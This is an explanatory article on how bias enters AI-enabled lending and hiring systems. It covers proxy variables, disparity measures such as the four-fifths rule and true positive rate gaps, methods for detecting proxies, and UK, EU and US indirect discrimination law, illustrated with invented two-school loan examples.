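# Where bias enters AI-enabled decision systems: proxy variables, training data and monitoring after deployment

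## Stages of an AI-enabled decision system and how outcomes are compared between groups

An AI-enabled decision system consists of a statistical model and the rules, thresholds and people that turn the model's score into a decision about a person. Lenders use such systems to approve or refuse loans, and employers use them to filter and rank job applicants. The model is usually built with machine learning. Its builders give a program many past cases with known outcomes, and the program works out a formula that predicts the outcome from the other facts on file.

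AI-enabled decision systems can heavily disadvantage one group even when the model has no data on anyone's race, sex or age. The school on an application form may reveal a lot about an applicant's ethnicity. The past cases used to train the model may reflect old prejudices or include too few people from a minority. A system whose results are even across groups in its first year may have uneven results by its third because different people now apply. Tracing such a problem to its source requires knowing at which stages people make choices about the system and how to measure differences in outcomes between groups.

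### One loan application from start to finish

Before a bank can use a model to assess loan applications, someone at the bank or its software vendor must choose what the model should predict. Creditworthiness cannot be measured directly. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) point out in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* that people created the concept for lending, and that nobody simply possesses or lacks it. The bank therefore picks something it can count, such as whether a borrower repaid in full. This recorded outcome is the label. Someone also chooses the inputs (income, existing debts, perhaps the school attended) and the past loans from which the model will learn.

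The fitted model gives each applicant a score, which estimates the probability that a person with those inputs will repay. If X is the inputs and Y = 1 means "repaid", the ideal score is r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). The bank then sets a threshold t and approves the applicants who score above it. Moving the threshold changes who gets a loan without changing the model. A threshold of one half gives the fewest errors, which is best for the bank if a wrong approval and a wrong refusal cost the same, but in lending they rarely do. For example, if a repaid loan earns the bank 10 and a default costs it 40, lending at repayment probability p is profitable on average only if 10p > 40(1 − p), which means p > 0.8.

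A loan officer may have the power to overrule the result, but this is a limited safeguard. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes "automation bias", the tendency to believe computers or follow their advice. Staff may also lack the time or skill to reach their own view, and some follow the score to limit their responsibility. Many of the discrimination risks are therefore similar whether or not a person approves the decision.

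The bank eventually records whether each borrower repaid, and those records may help train the next model, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Earlier decisions therefore shape the data used for later ones, and they can also change the lives of the people in the data. For this reason, Barocas and colleagues draw the whole process as a loop.

An AI-enabled decision system has three stages. Design covers choosing the outcome, inputs and data sources. Development covers preparing the training records, fitting and testing the model, and setting the threshold. Deployment covers live use, including staff overrides, recording outcomes and any retraining.

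Bias can enter at the design stage through the definition of the outcome. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, that definition puts them at a disadvantage, even if they outperform their colleagues in other respects. During development, bias can enter through training records, which may contain past discrimination. In the 1980s, a British medical school trained a program to sort applications using its earlier admissions decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's human selectors apparently had. During deployment, the population can come to differ from the one in the training records. If one group changes faster than another and nobody retrains the model, a gap can open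 between them that tests before launch could not have found.

### Disparity, bias and unlawful discrimination

The law forbids discrimination based on certain traits, such as race, sex, age or disability, which are called protected characteristics. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. US lawyers call it disparate treatment. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The nearest US term is disparate impact. A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent, as the US employment law firm Ogletree Deakins explains.

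A disparity is only a measured difference in outcomes between groups. In 2016, an investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery found that the service covered the homes of a much smaller share of Black people than of White people in many US cities, often less than half the share. Amazon replied that it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. This explanation does not remove the disparity. Barocas and colleagues treat whether it is justified and whether it does harm as open questions, and add that these rarely have simple answers.

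In statistics, "bias" means that an estimate is wrong on average, like delivery times that are always a few hours too early, whether or not social groups are involved. In discussions of discrimination, the term is most useful for a systematic fault in a system that disadvantages one group. Finding a disparity does not establish such a fault. In the textbook's simplified example, a hiring model predicts performance ratings from college grades and an interview score. One group gets lower predictions because its past members got lower ratings. Their managers may have been prejudiced, the workplace may have held them back, or the gap may have arisen in education years earlier. The hiring data alone cannot separate these explanations. Bias can also exist without a disparity. If one group repays its loans more reliably than another and both have the same approval rate, a fault in the model may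 be hiding the difference.

Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion that requires more than a measured difference in outcomes between groups. A US court that finds a disparate impact will hold the decision-maker liable only if the disparity was unjustified or avoidable.

### An invented example with two schools

In a hypothetical example, a lender receives 1,000 applications, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Every applicant went to one of two schools.

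| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North school | 640 | 40 | 680 |
| South school | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The lender rejects everyone who went to South and approves everyone else. It has no record of the applicants' groups and applies the same rule to everyone, yet it approves 640 of the 800 applicants from group A and 40 of the 200 from group B.

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get the favourable decision, here 80% for A and 20% for B. The adverse impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. For B it is 20 / 80 = 0.25, so an applicant from B is a quarter as likely as one from A to get the favourable decision. Separate tests are needed to establish whether school is only a proxy for group membership or has predictive value of its own, because the ratio alone cannot show this.

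### The four-fifths rule

The best-known benchmark for this ratio comes from US employment law. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines on hiring tests and other selection procedures (1978), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The school rule's ratio is 0.25, far below that threshold, but the lender is not an employer, so the comparison is only an analogy. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how the law on adverse impact under Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, may apply to hiring tools that use AI.

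The four-fifths threshold is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may mean little if the numbers are small. Suppose an employer hires 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 3 of 5 from another. The ratio is 1, but it would have been 0.67 if the employer had hired only 2 of the 5. When numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines suggest looking at a longer period or at the same procedure in use elsewhere. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. If 10,000 people apply from each group and the selection rates are 50% and 45%, the ratio is 0.9, but chance would almost never produce such a gap, and it amounts to 500 people.

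Selection rates also depend on who applies. An employer that has discouraged one group from applying may still have an acceptable selection rate for the few members who applied. A recruitment drive can lower a group's rate by bringing in many applicants who are not typical of the group.

A system can also pass the four-fifths test when its rejection rates differ widely between groups. For example, selection rates of 90% and 75% have a ratio of 0.83, which is above the 0.8 threshold. The corresponding rejection rates are 10% and 25%, so members of the second group are two and a half times as likely to be rejected.

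Which step is measured also matters, particularly for AI tools. Under the EEOC guidelines, agencies usually start with the whole selection process, and if its overall result has no adverse impact, they will not normally expect the employer to examine the individual steps. A screening model that rejects many applicants from group B could therefore go unexamined if interviewers later favour the group B applicants who pass, even though this does not help those the model rejected.

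The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC then listed the guidelines for rescission, with a final rule projected for November 2026 to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not change Title VII itself. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims under it, and the employer would still have to prove that its procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

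### Gaps in true positive rates and in accuracy

The true positive rate, unlike the selection rate, takes account of who merits a favourable decision. It is the share of people labelled as meriting a favourable decision who get one, or P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), where Y = 1 means "labelled as meriting approval" and Ŷ = 1 means "approved". For a lender, it is the share of approvals among applicants who would repay. The true positive rate gap is the difference between two groups' true positive rates.

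In the two-school example, if three quarters of the applicants in every cell of the table would repay, school has no bearing on repayment. Group A then has 600 people who would repay, and the lender approves the 480 who went to North, a true positive rate of 80%. Group B has 150 people who would repay, and the lender approves 30 of them, a rate of 20%, which is 60 percentage points lower.

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the label, P(Ŷ = Y). For group A the lender is right about the 480 good borrowers it approves and the 40 bad ones it refuses, which makes 520 of 800, or 65%. For group B it is right about 30 and 40, or 35%. The accuracy gap is 30 points. (Lending to everybody would have been 75% accurate for both groups.)

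Barocas and colleagues warn that developers often test only overall accuracy, and that a low overall error rate can hide terrible performance for a minority. An overall error rate of 5% on these 1,000 applicants means 50 mistakes. If all 50 fell on group B's 200 members, the error rate would be 25% for group B and zero for group A. Equal accuracy can also hide differences between groups, because it counts wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals alike. If a model's only errors are wrongly approving a tenth of one group and wrongly refusing a tenth of the other, it is 90% accurate for each.

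Both measures depend on the label, which can be missing or unfair. The bank knows only whether the people it lent to repaid, so it cannot directly count the good borrowers it refused. If the label is unfair, as when prejudiced managers write the performance reviews, a model can have equal measured true positive rates and still pass over good people whom the reviews rated too low.

### Why equal selection rates and equal true positive rates can conflict

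A system often cannot satisfy every measure at once when the groups differ in the recorded outcome. In a simplified example, a bank that knows exactly who will repay has money for twelve loans and ten applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Eight applicants from A and four from B would repay.

| How the bank lends | Loans to A (repaid + defaulted) | Loans to B (repaid + defaulted) | Selection rates, A and B | True positive rates, A and B |
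|---|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone who would repay | 8 + 0 | 4 + 0 | 80% and 40% | 100% and 100% |
| Six loans per group, good borrowers first | 6 + 0 | 4 + 2 | 60% and 60% | 75% and 100% |
| Six loans per group, true positive rates made equal | 6 + 0 | 3 + 3 | 60% and 60% | 75% and 75% |

If the bank lends to everyone who would repay and no one else, the true positive rates are equal and the adverse impact ratio is 0.5. Equalising the selection rates means refusing two people from A who would repay and lending to two from B who would default. The last row satisfies both measures, but only because the bank refuses one member of B who would repay and lends to three who would default. No sensible lender would do this, and the loans would not help the three who default.

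The reason is a short identity. Write b for the share of a group that would repay (its base rate), TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, the share of people who would default but get a loan anyway. Then:

selection rate = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

Suppose a more realistic model has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20% in both groups. With base rates of 0.8 and 0.4, the selection rates are 76% and 48%, a ratio of 0.63. When TPR and FPR are equal across groups but base rates differ, the selection rates must also differ, unless the model approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate and so is useless for telling them apart.

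Which measure should take priority depends on why the recorded outcomes differ. If twice as many people in A really would repay, equalizing selection rates means lending to people who will default. If the records understate how well members of B repay, or would have repaid on the terms offered to A, equalizing true positive rates repeats that error in the decisions.

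## What makes a variable a proxy

In the two-school example, the lender's rule puts group B at a disadvantage because an applicant's school carries information about their group, which makes school a proxy. Almost any fact about a person carries a little such information, so writers on discrimination have tried to narrow the term. They disagree about whether the definition should depend on how strongly an input reveals group membership, why it predicts the outcome, or what the person who chose it intended.

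### Correlation, close proxies and proxy capacity

The broadest definition of a proxy is any input that correlates with a protected characteristic and could lead to indirect discrimination. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues use the word in roughly this sense in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017). A ban on all such inputs would be too broad, because income correlates with race and length of credit history correlates with age, and lenders have good reasons to look at both. Barocas points out in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (2019) that there is no obvious level of correlation at which to start worrying. It is also unclear how relevant an input must be to justify using it despite the correlation.

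Half of the applicants from South school belong to group B, compared with 20% of all applicants. The odds of belonging to B are 1 to 4 among all applicants (200 people against 800) and even among those from South (160 against 160), so they are four times as high for South applicants. This ratio measures how strongly attending South indicates membership of group B, but not whether school is related to repaying a loan.

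A close proxy is an input that predicts the outcome solely or largely because of its link to a protected characteristic. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) use a similar idea in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. Their example is a life insurer that uses a model to charge more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which strongly predict some cancers. Membership is a proxy for genetic risk, because it would probably stop predicting claims if the model also included applicants' genes. It is probably not a proxy for race in this sense, even if Black applicants end up paying more, because it would predict claims just as well if the model also included race.

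The same check works for the two schools. The table gives invented repayment rates for two scenarios.

| | A, North | A, South | B, North | B, South | All North | All South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only group matters | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 89.4% | 85% |
| Only school matters | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |

If repayment depends only on group, a model without group data will still predict that South graduates repay less often, because more of them belong to B. School is a close proxy for group because it makes no difference to repayment within each group. Using it also leads to poor decisions. If the lender requires a predicted repayment rate of at least 87%, it refuses 160 members of A from South, though they repay at 90%, and approves 40 members of B from North, though they repay at 80%.

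If only school affects the outcome, school has predictive value of its own, and adding group to the model would not change its predictions. A lender that rejects everyone from South still approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Showing that an input is not a close proxy therefore does not reduce the disparity in approval rates.

Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, imagines a bank that can predict default perfectly from surname changes and the number of joint accounts. When an analyst adds marital status to the model, both inputs lose all their predictive power. Real inputs usually lose only some of it, and someone has to decide how large a loss makes an input a close proxy. The answer also depends on the outcome the model predicts and on whether the records of that outcome are biased.

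Hellman (2025) objects in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that this definition misses a standard example, the use of zip code as a proxy for race in redlining, where lenders and other businesses refuse services to areas with many Black residents. Zip code predicts repayment partly because it reflects wealth and income, so it would remain predictive in a model that included race. It is therefore not a proxy if its predictive value has to come only from its link to race.

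*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) separates proxy capacity from proxy use. Proxy capacity is the extent to which someone could recreate the protected characteristic from the input, regardless of the outcome. South school has the same capacity in both scenarios. Proxy use is whether the model relies on the input to a group's disadvantage. A program could probably work out skin colour from a photograph of a face, but not every face-recognition system uses that information against anyone. The basic test of use is to change the input, hold everything else fixed and see whether the score changes. Under the two-school rule, changing "South" to "North" turns every refusal into an approval.

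### Why removing the protected characteristic does not remove its information

The simplest safeguard, known as fairness through unawareness, is to leave the protected characteristic out of the model. It fails when other inputs contain the same information, which Barocas calls redundant encoding.

Weerts and colleagues distinguish simple proxies, where one input is enough to infer a protected characteristic, from complex proxies, where several inputs reveal it together. They illustrate a complex proxy with a boys' school that began admitting girls in a certain year. Once the school has plenty of female graduates, attendance alone is weak evidence of a person's sex, and age alone is no evidence at all. But anyone who attended and is above a certain age must be a man.

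*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) gives an example based on a German credit dataset. A model rates a male applicant a good risk. The facts that guarantee this rating include being single and borrowing for a car, but not his gender. No woman in the data meets both conditions, so only a man could have got the rating on those grounds.

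Several weak proxies can also combine into a strong one. Suppose that each of five facts about an applicant doubles the odds that the applicant belongs to group B, and that the facts are independent within each group. One fact raises the probability from 20% to 33%, and all five raise it to 89%. Real inputs overlap (postcode and income carry some of the same information), so the combined probability is usually lower than this calculation suggests.

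*How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) examined the health records of more than 7.7 million patients. Names and locations helped to predict race, but further health information added little, and the predictions remained noisy. A long list of inputs therefore does not automatically reveal someone's race. However, loan and job applications contain different facts from medical records, including schools and employers, and predictions that are poor on average may still be very good for some people.

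Prince and Schwarcz are more pessimistic about cases in which the protected characteristic helps predict the outcome. They consider proxy discrimination by AI virtually inevitable in these cases if no permitted input captures the underlying cause more directly. When the obvious proxies are banned, the model uses less obvious ones. Unawareness can also hinder checking, because a lender with neither group data nor estimates of it cannot find out whether school predicts repayment within each group.

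### How analysts measure proxies

The most familiar measure is the correlation coefficient, which is 0 when two variables have no linear relationship and 1 or −1 when their relationship is perfectly linear. The correlation between attending South and belonging to group B is 0.51.

Correlation compares one input with one characteristic, so it cannot detect complex proxies, which are formed by a combination of inputs. Weerts and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict the protected characteristic from a set of inputs. If that model predicts it accurately, the inputs have high proxy capacity. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the decision model, so that the check can detect the same kinds of combination.

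A common score for a model that predicts group membership is the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A model that uses only school to predict membership in group B has an AUC of 0.80.

Both measures are averages over everyone, so they can be low even when an input reveals a lot about a few people. Suppose there are 10,000 job applicants, half of them women, and 100 of the women attended a women's college. The correlation between attending the college and being a woman is only 0.10, and the AUC is 0.51, barely better than guessing. Yet an employer who sees the college's name on a CV knows the applicant's sex.

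Weerts and colleagues scored each input in a dataset from the 1994 US census by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. On a scale from 0 to 1, a person's relationship to the householder scored only 0.27 for sex. This low score hid a strong link in the raw counts, where 19,715 of the 19,716 people listed as "husband" were men.

### Sharma's test for concentrated membership

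Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes looking for an input's most revealing value instead of taking an average. Sharma works at Upstart, a US lending platform whose use of school data has drawn scrutiny. Upstart funded the research, has a commercial interest in the methods and has patents pending on some of them.

The test divides an input's values into ranges, such as tenths of the applicants ordered by income, or treats each category separately. The analyst calculates the share of people in each range who belong to the group and takes the highest share. The input counts as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold T:

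T = Bπ/(1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants. B (not the group B of the school example) is the factor by which being in the range must multiply the odds of group membership, so it sets how strong the evidence must be.

The formula adjusts for group size because a fixed threshold would treat groups very differently. Suppose an input counted as a proxy whenever 95% of the people in some range belonged to the group. For a group that makes up half of all applicants, being in the range would have to multiply the odds of membership by 19. For a group that makes up 3%, the factor would be about 614, so proxies for small minorities would nearly always go undetected. For a group that makes up 80%, it would be only 4.75. Sharma keeps the factor the same for every group, so the threshold varies with group size.

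In the school example, π is 0.2 and attending South multiplies the odds of belonging to the group by 4, so half of South's applicants belong to it. With B set at 3, the threshold is 43% and school counts as a proxy. With B at 19, the level Sharma uses for illustration in most of the experiments, the threshold is 83% and school does not count as one. These results are the same whether repayment depends only on group or only on school, because repayment is not part of the test.

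The choice of B therefore largely decides the outcome, and Sharma leaves that choice to the organization running the test. One suggestion is to use inputs that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. This is practical, but it builds the industry's current habits into the standard. A lender that wants to keep an input also has a reason to choose a high B.

Sharma's experiments show that average measures such as correlation and AUC can miss a part of an input's range where group members are concentrated. At one setting of an artificial input, group members made up 86% of the people in a narrow band in the middle of the range, compared with 20% overall, but the correlation was 0.02 and the AUC was 0.52. The AUC was low partly because Sharma calculated it by ranking people on the input's raw value. A decision tree could isolate the band and would reach an AUC of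 about 0.72.

The advantage is clearer for rare values. In the census data, 9.6% of all people were Black, compared with 92.5% of the 106 people born in Jamaica. The AUC for that birthplace was 0.50.

The result also depends on the size of the ranges. If each range contained one person, the highest share would always be 100%, while very wide ranges would hide small concentrations of group members. Lenders also often have to estimate race from surnames and addresses, and errors in those estimates distort the measured shares. In Sharma's example, a range that is really 95% group members appears to be 86%. Lowering the threshold can correct for this, but not when the input being tested was also used to estimate race, as zip code often is. School may cause a similar problem if people tend to live near the school they attended.

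Lenders usually drop an input they identify as a proxy, which can make predictions worse. Sharma instead proposes a "feature adjuster", in which a second model uses the applicant's other inputs to calculate a correction, and the system adds it to the original value. Training rewards corrections that are small and break up the concentrations of group members. Training requires group data, but scoring a new applicant does not.

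A test on Californian census data involved predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. People who gave their race as "some other race" made up 12% of the sample but 29% of those without a high-school diploma. One version of the adjuster reduced the highest share to 16% and kept about three quarters of the AUC gain from education.

The final model receives both the adjusted value and the other inputs used to calculate the adjuster's correction, so a flexible enough model could work out the correction, subtract it and recover the original value. An adjusted input can therefore pass the test on its own while the full set of inputs reveals as much as before. Sharma does not claim that adjusted inputs satisfy discrimination law in general.

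### Combinations that form inside a model

Sharma acknowledges that testing inputs one at a time cannot rule out complex proxies. Each of the five weak clues described earlier raises the probability of membership in group B only to 33%, so each would pass at B = 3, where the threshold is 43%. Together, however, they raise the probability to 89%.

Testing every combination of inputs is unrealistic. Weerts and colleagues warn that the number of combinations and subgroups grows exponentially, and with so many tests, some combinations will look like proxies by chance. Predicting group membership from all the inputs at once avoids this problem, but it shows only what a model could infer. Datta and colleagues note that almost any protected characteristic can be predicted from enough inputs, so banning inputs that jointly reveal one would rule out most machine-learned models.

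Datta and colleagues look for proxies inside the model. A model performs a series of intermediate calculations, such as checking whether a zip code is on a list, before it produces a decision. Datta and colleagues look for an intermediate result that is closely associated with the protected characteristic and also affects the final output. The analyst chooses how strong the association and the effect must be.

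One example is a bank that serves four zip codes, two mainly White and two mainly Black. If the bank lends only in the two mainly White zip codes, checking whether an applicant lives in one of them is a stand-in for race. If it lends in one mainly White and one mainly Black zip code, perhaps because both are suburban, an applicant's zip code still indicates race, but the result of the bank's check does not. Testing zip code alone would give the same result in both cases.

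The intermediate result and race must each predict the other. This requirement keeps the method from flagging a whole zip code as a proxy when only one digit reveals race and the model ignores that digit. But a two-way measure can miss some proxies. Attendance at a women's college predicts sex almost perfectly, but sex barely predicts attendance because few women go to one. A two-way measure would therefore give attendance a low score, while Sharma's test would identify it as a proxy.

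The method also requires full access to the model and data on the protected characteristic. Datta and colleagues designed it for relatively simple models, such as decision trees and logistic regression. A person still has to judge whether each proxy the method finds is acceptable.

### Whether using a proxy is as wrong as using the trait

Hellman argues that no measurement can settle whether an input should count as a proxy. The law forbids lenders and employers from using race or sex even when doing so would improve their predictions, so inaccuracy cannot be the only reason this is wrong. Calling an input a proxy may mean only that it is connected to a protected trait, or it may mean that people should treat it as if it were that trait. Hellman thinks the second meaning matters more.

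Descriptive definitions do not settle when a variable should count as a proxy. The close-proxy definition covers the Facebook group for people with a genetic risk but misses redlining. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson ties proxies to a history of discrimination. This explains why zip code counts but not why the Facebook group should, because people with a genetic risk would seek each other out even in a society that had never mistreated them. US constitutional law uses intention as the test. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that a hiring preference for military veterans, nearly all of whom were men, was not sex discrimination unless lawmakers had adopted it because of its effect on women. By that standard, almost no machine-learned model would contain a proxy.

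For Hellman, what makes a variable a proxy depends on what discrimination is and why some traits have special protection. Hellman holds that someone discriminates by race if race causes them to treat a person differently, whether or not they realize it. On this view, traits such as race and sex deserve protection because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them. Using a proxy is wrong for the same reason if it sends a similarly demeaning message.

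Hellman applies this to a model that downgrades job applicants who went to Wellesley or Smith, two women's colleges in the US. Sex affects who attends Wellesley, and it is widely known as a women's college. Excluding its graduates therefore expresses much the same thing as excluding women, even if nobody intended it. Zip code is a less clear case, and Hellman's argument there depends on public awareness of redlining. On this view, a university's preference for applicants whose parents did not attend college is not a proxy for race, even if the university adopted it to increase racial diversity, because it does not demean anyone in the way that using race might.

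People who think discrimination depends on the decision-maker's reasons will reject the first step. A model has no reasons, so on their view it cannot commit proxy discrimination unless a person directs it to. Johnson's account implies a different objection, that the history of discrimination matters in itself and not only because people remember it. Hellman defended the view about demeaning treatment in an earlier book and only sketches it in this paper.

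Complex proxies are a harder problem for Hellman's account. A hiring model might combine forty inputs in a way that excludes women as reliably as a rule against hiring Wellesley graduates. If nobody knows about the combination, it is hard to see what it expresses, so Hellman's account might not count it as a proxy at all, even though the women would still lose the jobs. Anyone who thinks that loss is the main wrong will want a definition that does not depend on public understanding.

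### Deliberate masking and accidental proxies

Masking means using neutral-looking inputs to hide deliberate discrimination. Redlining is the classic case. Prince and Schwarcz describe financial firms that refused to serve areas with mostly Black residents as a covert way to discriminate. Proxies in machine-learned models, however, are usually accidental. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) write that discrimination from data mining is almost always unintentional, and that this can make its source unusually hard to identify or to explain to a court.

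A model can also make masking harder to detect. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that approves keen borrowers in mainly White areas and refuses them in mainly Black ones. To even out the figures, it does the reverse for applicants with little interest in a loan, who are less likely to accept one. If half of the applicants in every area are keen, the approval rate is 50% everywhere and the adverse impact ratio is 1, even though the bank has used race to decide which keen applicants get loans. Comparing approval rates for keen applicants alone would expose the scheme, but an auditor would have to think of doing that. Examining the model's internal calculations would reveal it directly.

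Measures of proxy capacity cannot distinguish masking from accident, because an input reveals the same amount whatever the motive for choosing it. Evidence of intent must come from other sources, such as records of why someone added the input. Fagan suggests that an innocent explanation is hard to believe if an input correlates strongly and conspicuously with race but does little to achieve a lawful goal. Fagan also proposes removing proxies whenever doing so does not reduce accuracy. That rule would not remove school in the scenario where only group matters, because school indicates group and dropping it would make the lender's predictions slightly worse.

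An accidental proxy can also become deliberate. If the lender's analysts obtain group data, find that school predicts nothing within either group, and still keep it in the model, they are knowingly scoring applicants by group.

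## When relying on a proxy is indirect discrimination

A lender that rejects everyone from South school may be acting lawfully, however strongly school indicates ethnicity. Courts also consider how the rule affects that ethnic group and whether the lender can justify the rule. The British, EU and US tests have similar parts but differ in who has to prove what. The US federal government has been trying since 2025 to end this kind of liability.

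### Section 19 of Britain's Equality Act

Suppose that group B is an ethnic minority and the lender operates in Britain. Under section 19 of the *Equality Act 2010*, a claim of indirect discrimination has four elements:

1. The lender applies a "provision, criterion or practice" to people with and without the protected characteristic.
2. It puts people with the characteristic at a particular disadvantage.
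3. It puts the claimant at that disadvantage.
4. The lender cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

The school rule meets the first element. The lender applies it to everyone, and half of the people the lender refuses under it belong to group A. The phrase "provision, criterion or practice" is broad enough to cover a written policy, a score threshold or the use of a particular input in a model.

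Group disadvantage is also easy to show, because the lender approves 20% of group B and 80% of group A. The Act has no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule, but a gap this wide would very probably be enough. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court ruled that claimants do not have to explain why the disadvantage occurs. Civil servants had challenged a promotion test on which the pass rate of ethnic minority candidates was about 40% of the White pass rate, and nobody knew why. The ruling helps people challenging a model whose builders cannot explain a disparity.

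The third element is that the individual claimant must share the group's disadvantage. A member of B who went to North gets the loan and has no claim. The court in *Essop* said that a candidate who failed the test because they did not prepare or turn up would not have suffered the group's disadvantage. A lender could similarly resist a claim from someone it would have refused anyway, say for having no income. But the *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* confirm that a policy can be discriminatory if it would put a person at a disadvantage when applied. Someone from South who hears about the rule and never applies may therefore have a claim.

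Members of group A can sometimes claim too. Since January 2024, section 19A has protected people who lack the protected characteristic but suffer substantively the same disadvantage as those who have it. The 160 members of A from South fit this description, so all 320 rejected applicants could sue. The idea comes from a 2015 EU court case about an electricity company that put its meters out of reach, six or seven metres up, in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district but was not Roma.

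The fourth element usually decides the case, and the burden of proof is on the lender. Limiting losses from default is a legitimate aim. The UK Supreme Court said in *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012) that, to be proportionate, a rule must also be appropriate and reasonably necessary for achieving its aim. That case was itself about an educational requirement. The police had reserved their top pay grade for legal advisers with a law degree, and a 61-year-old adviser could not have finished one before retiring.

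Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 10 and a default costs it 60. Lending is then profitable only if the probability of repayment is above about 86%. If only school affects repayment, South graduates repay at 80%, and lending to all 320 would lose the lender 1,280. Refusing them clearly serves the lender's aim. The lender would still have to show that it could not have protected itself in a less damaging way, perhaps by offering smaller loans or asking for a guarantor.

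If only group affects repayment, South graduates repay at 85% on average, and refusing them all saves the lender just 160, because it gives up a profit of 480 on members of A to avoid a loss of 640 on members of B. The lender would find it very hard to defend a rule that turns away so many good customers and works only because it picks out an ethnic minority.

Indirect discrimination law does not help people whose disadvantage has no connection with a protected characteristic. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, give the example of Dutch insurers that charged drivers more if their apartment number included a letter, such as 4A. If members of both racial groups were equally likely to attend South, rejecting its graduates might be just as arbitrary, but it would not be indirect race discrimination.

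The EU test has the same structure. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice is indirect discrimination if it would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are "appropriate and necessary". The directive covers employment and services available to the public, such as loans. EU law on age and disability discrimination is mostly limited to work.

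### The three steps of disparate impact

The US test also began with an educational requirement. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. According to the 1960 census, 34% of White men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The company could not show that having a diploma was related to doing the work, and employees without one were performing well. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that the requirement was unlawful even if the company had not meant to discriminate.

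Employment cases now follow three steps. First, the claimant identifies a practice and shows that it causes a disparity. Second, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Third, if the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a different model or rule that serves the same legitimate need with a smaller disparity.

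Until July 2026, federal rules applied a similar test to lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main federal law against credit discrimination. Regulation B, which implements the Act, called it the "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) abolished the test in its rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which summarizes the old commentary. Under that commentary, a practice with a disproportionately negative effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably achieve as well by less disparate means.

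A challenge to the school rule would pass the first step in either scenario, because the adverse impact ratio is 0.25. At the second step, the lender would point to its repayment data. In an example from the old commentary, a minimum income for an overdraft might exclude more women and minority applicants, but would probably be permissible if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness at that level of credit. This suggests that the lender would need the same kind of evidence about South school. The other side could then propose an alternative.

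The third step requires the claimant in a US employment case to find the better alternative, often without access to the model or its training data. This is an important difference from British law, under which the employer or lender has to justify what it did.

### When a close proxy becomes direct discrimination

The difference between direct and indirect discrimination matters because direct discrimination generally cannot be justified, although Britain makes an exception for age. An accurate prediction is not a defence either. Women live longer than men on average, so a Los Angeles city department made its female employees pay more into their pensions. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled this unlawful, although nobody disputed the statistics.

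A lender that relies on a close proxy may be using the protected characteristic under another name. In the scenario where only group matters, an applicant's school helps predict repayment only because it indicates how likely the applicant is to belong to B. If the lender may not count ethnicity against people, it is hard to see why it may count their school against them just because school predicts ethnicity.

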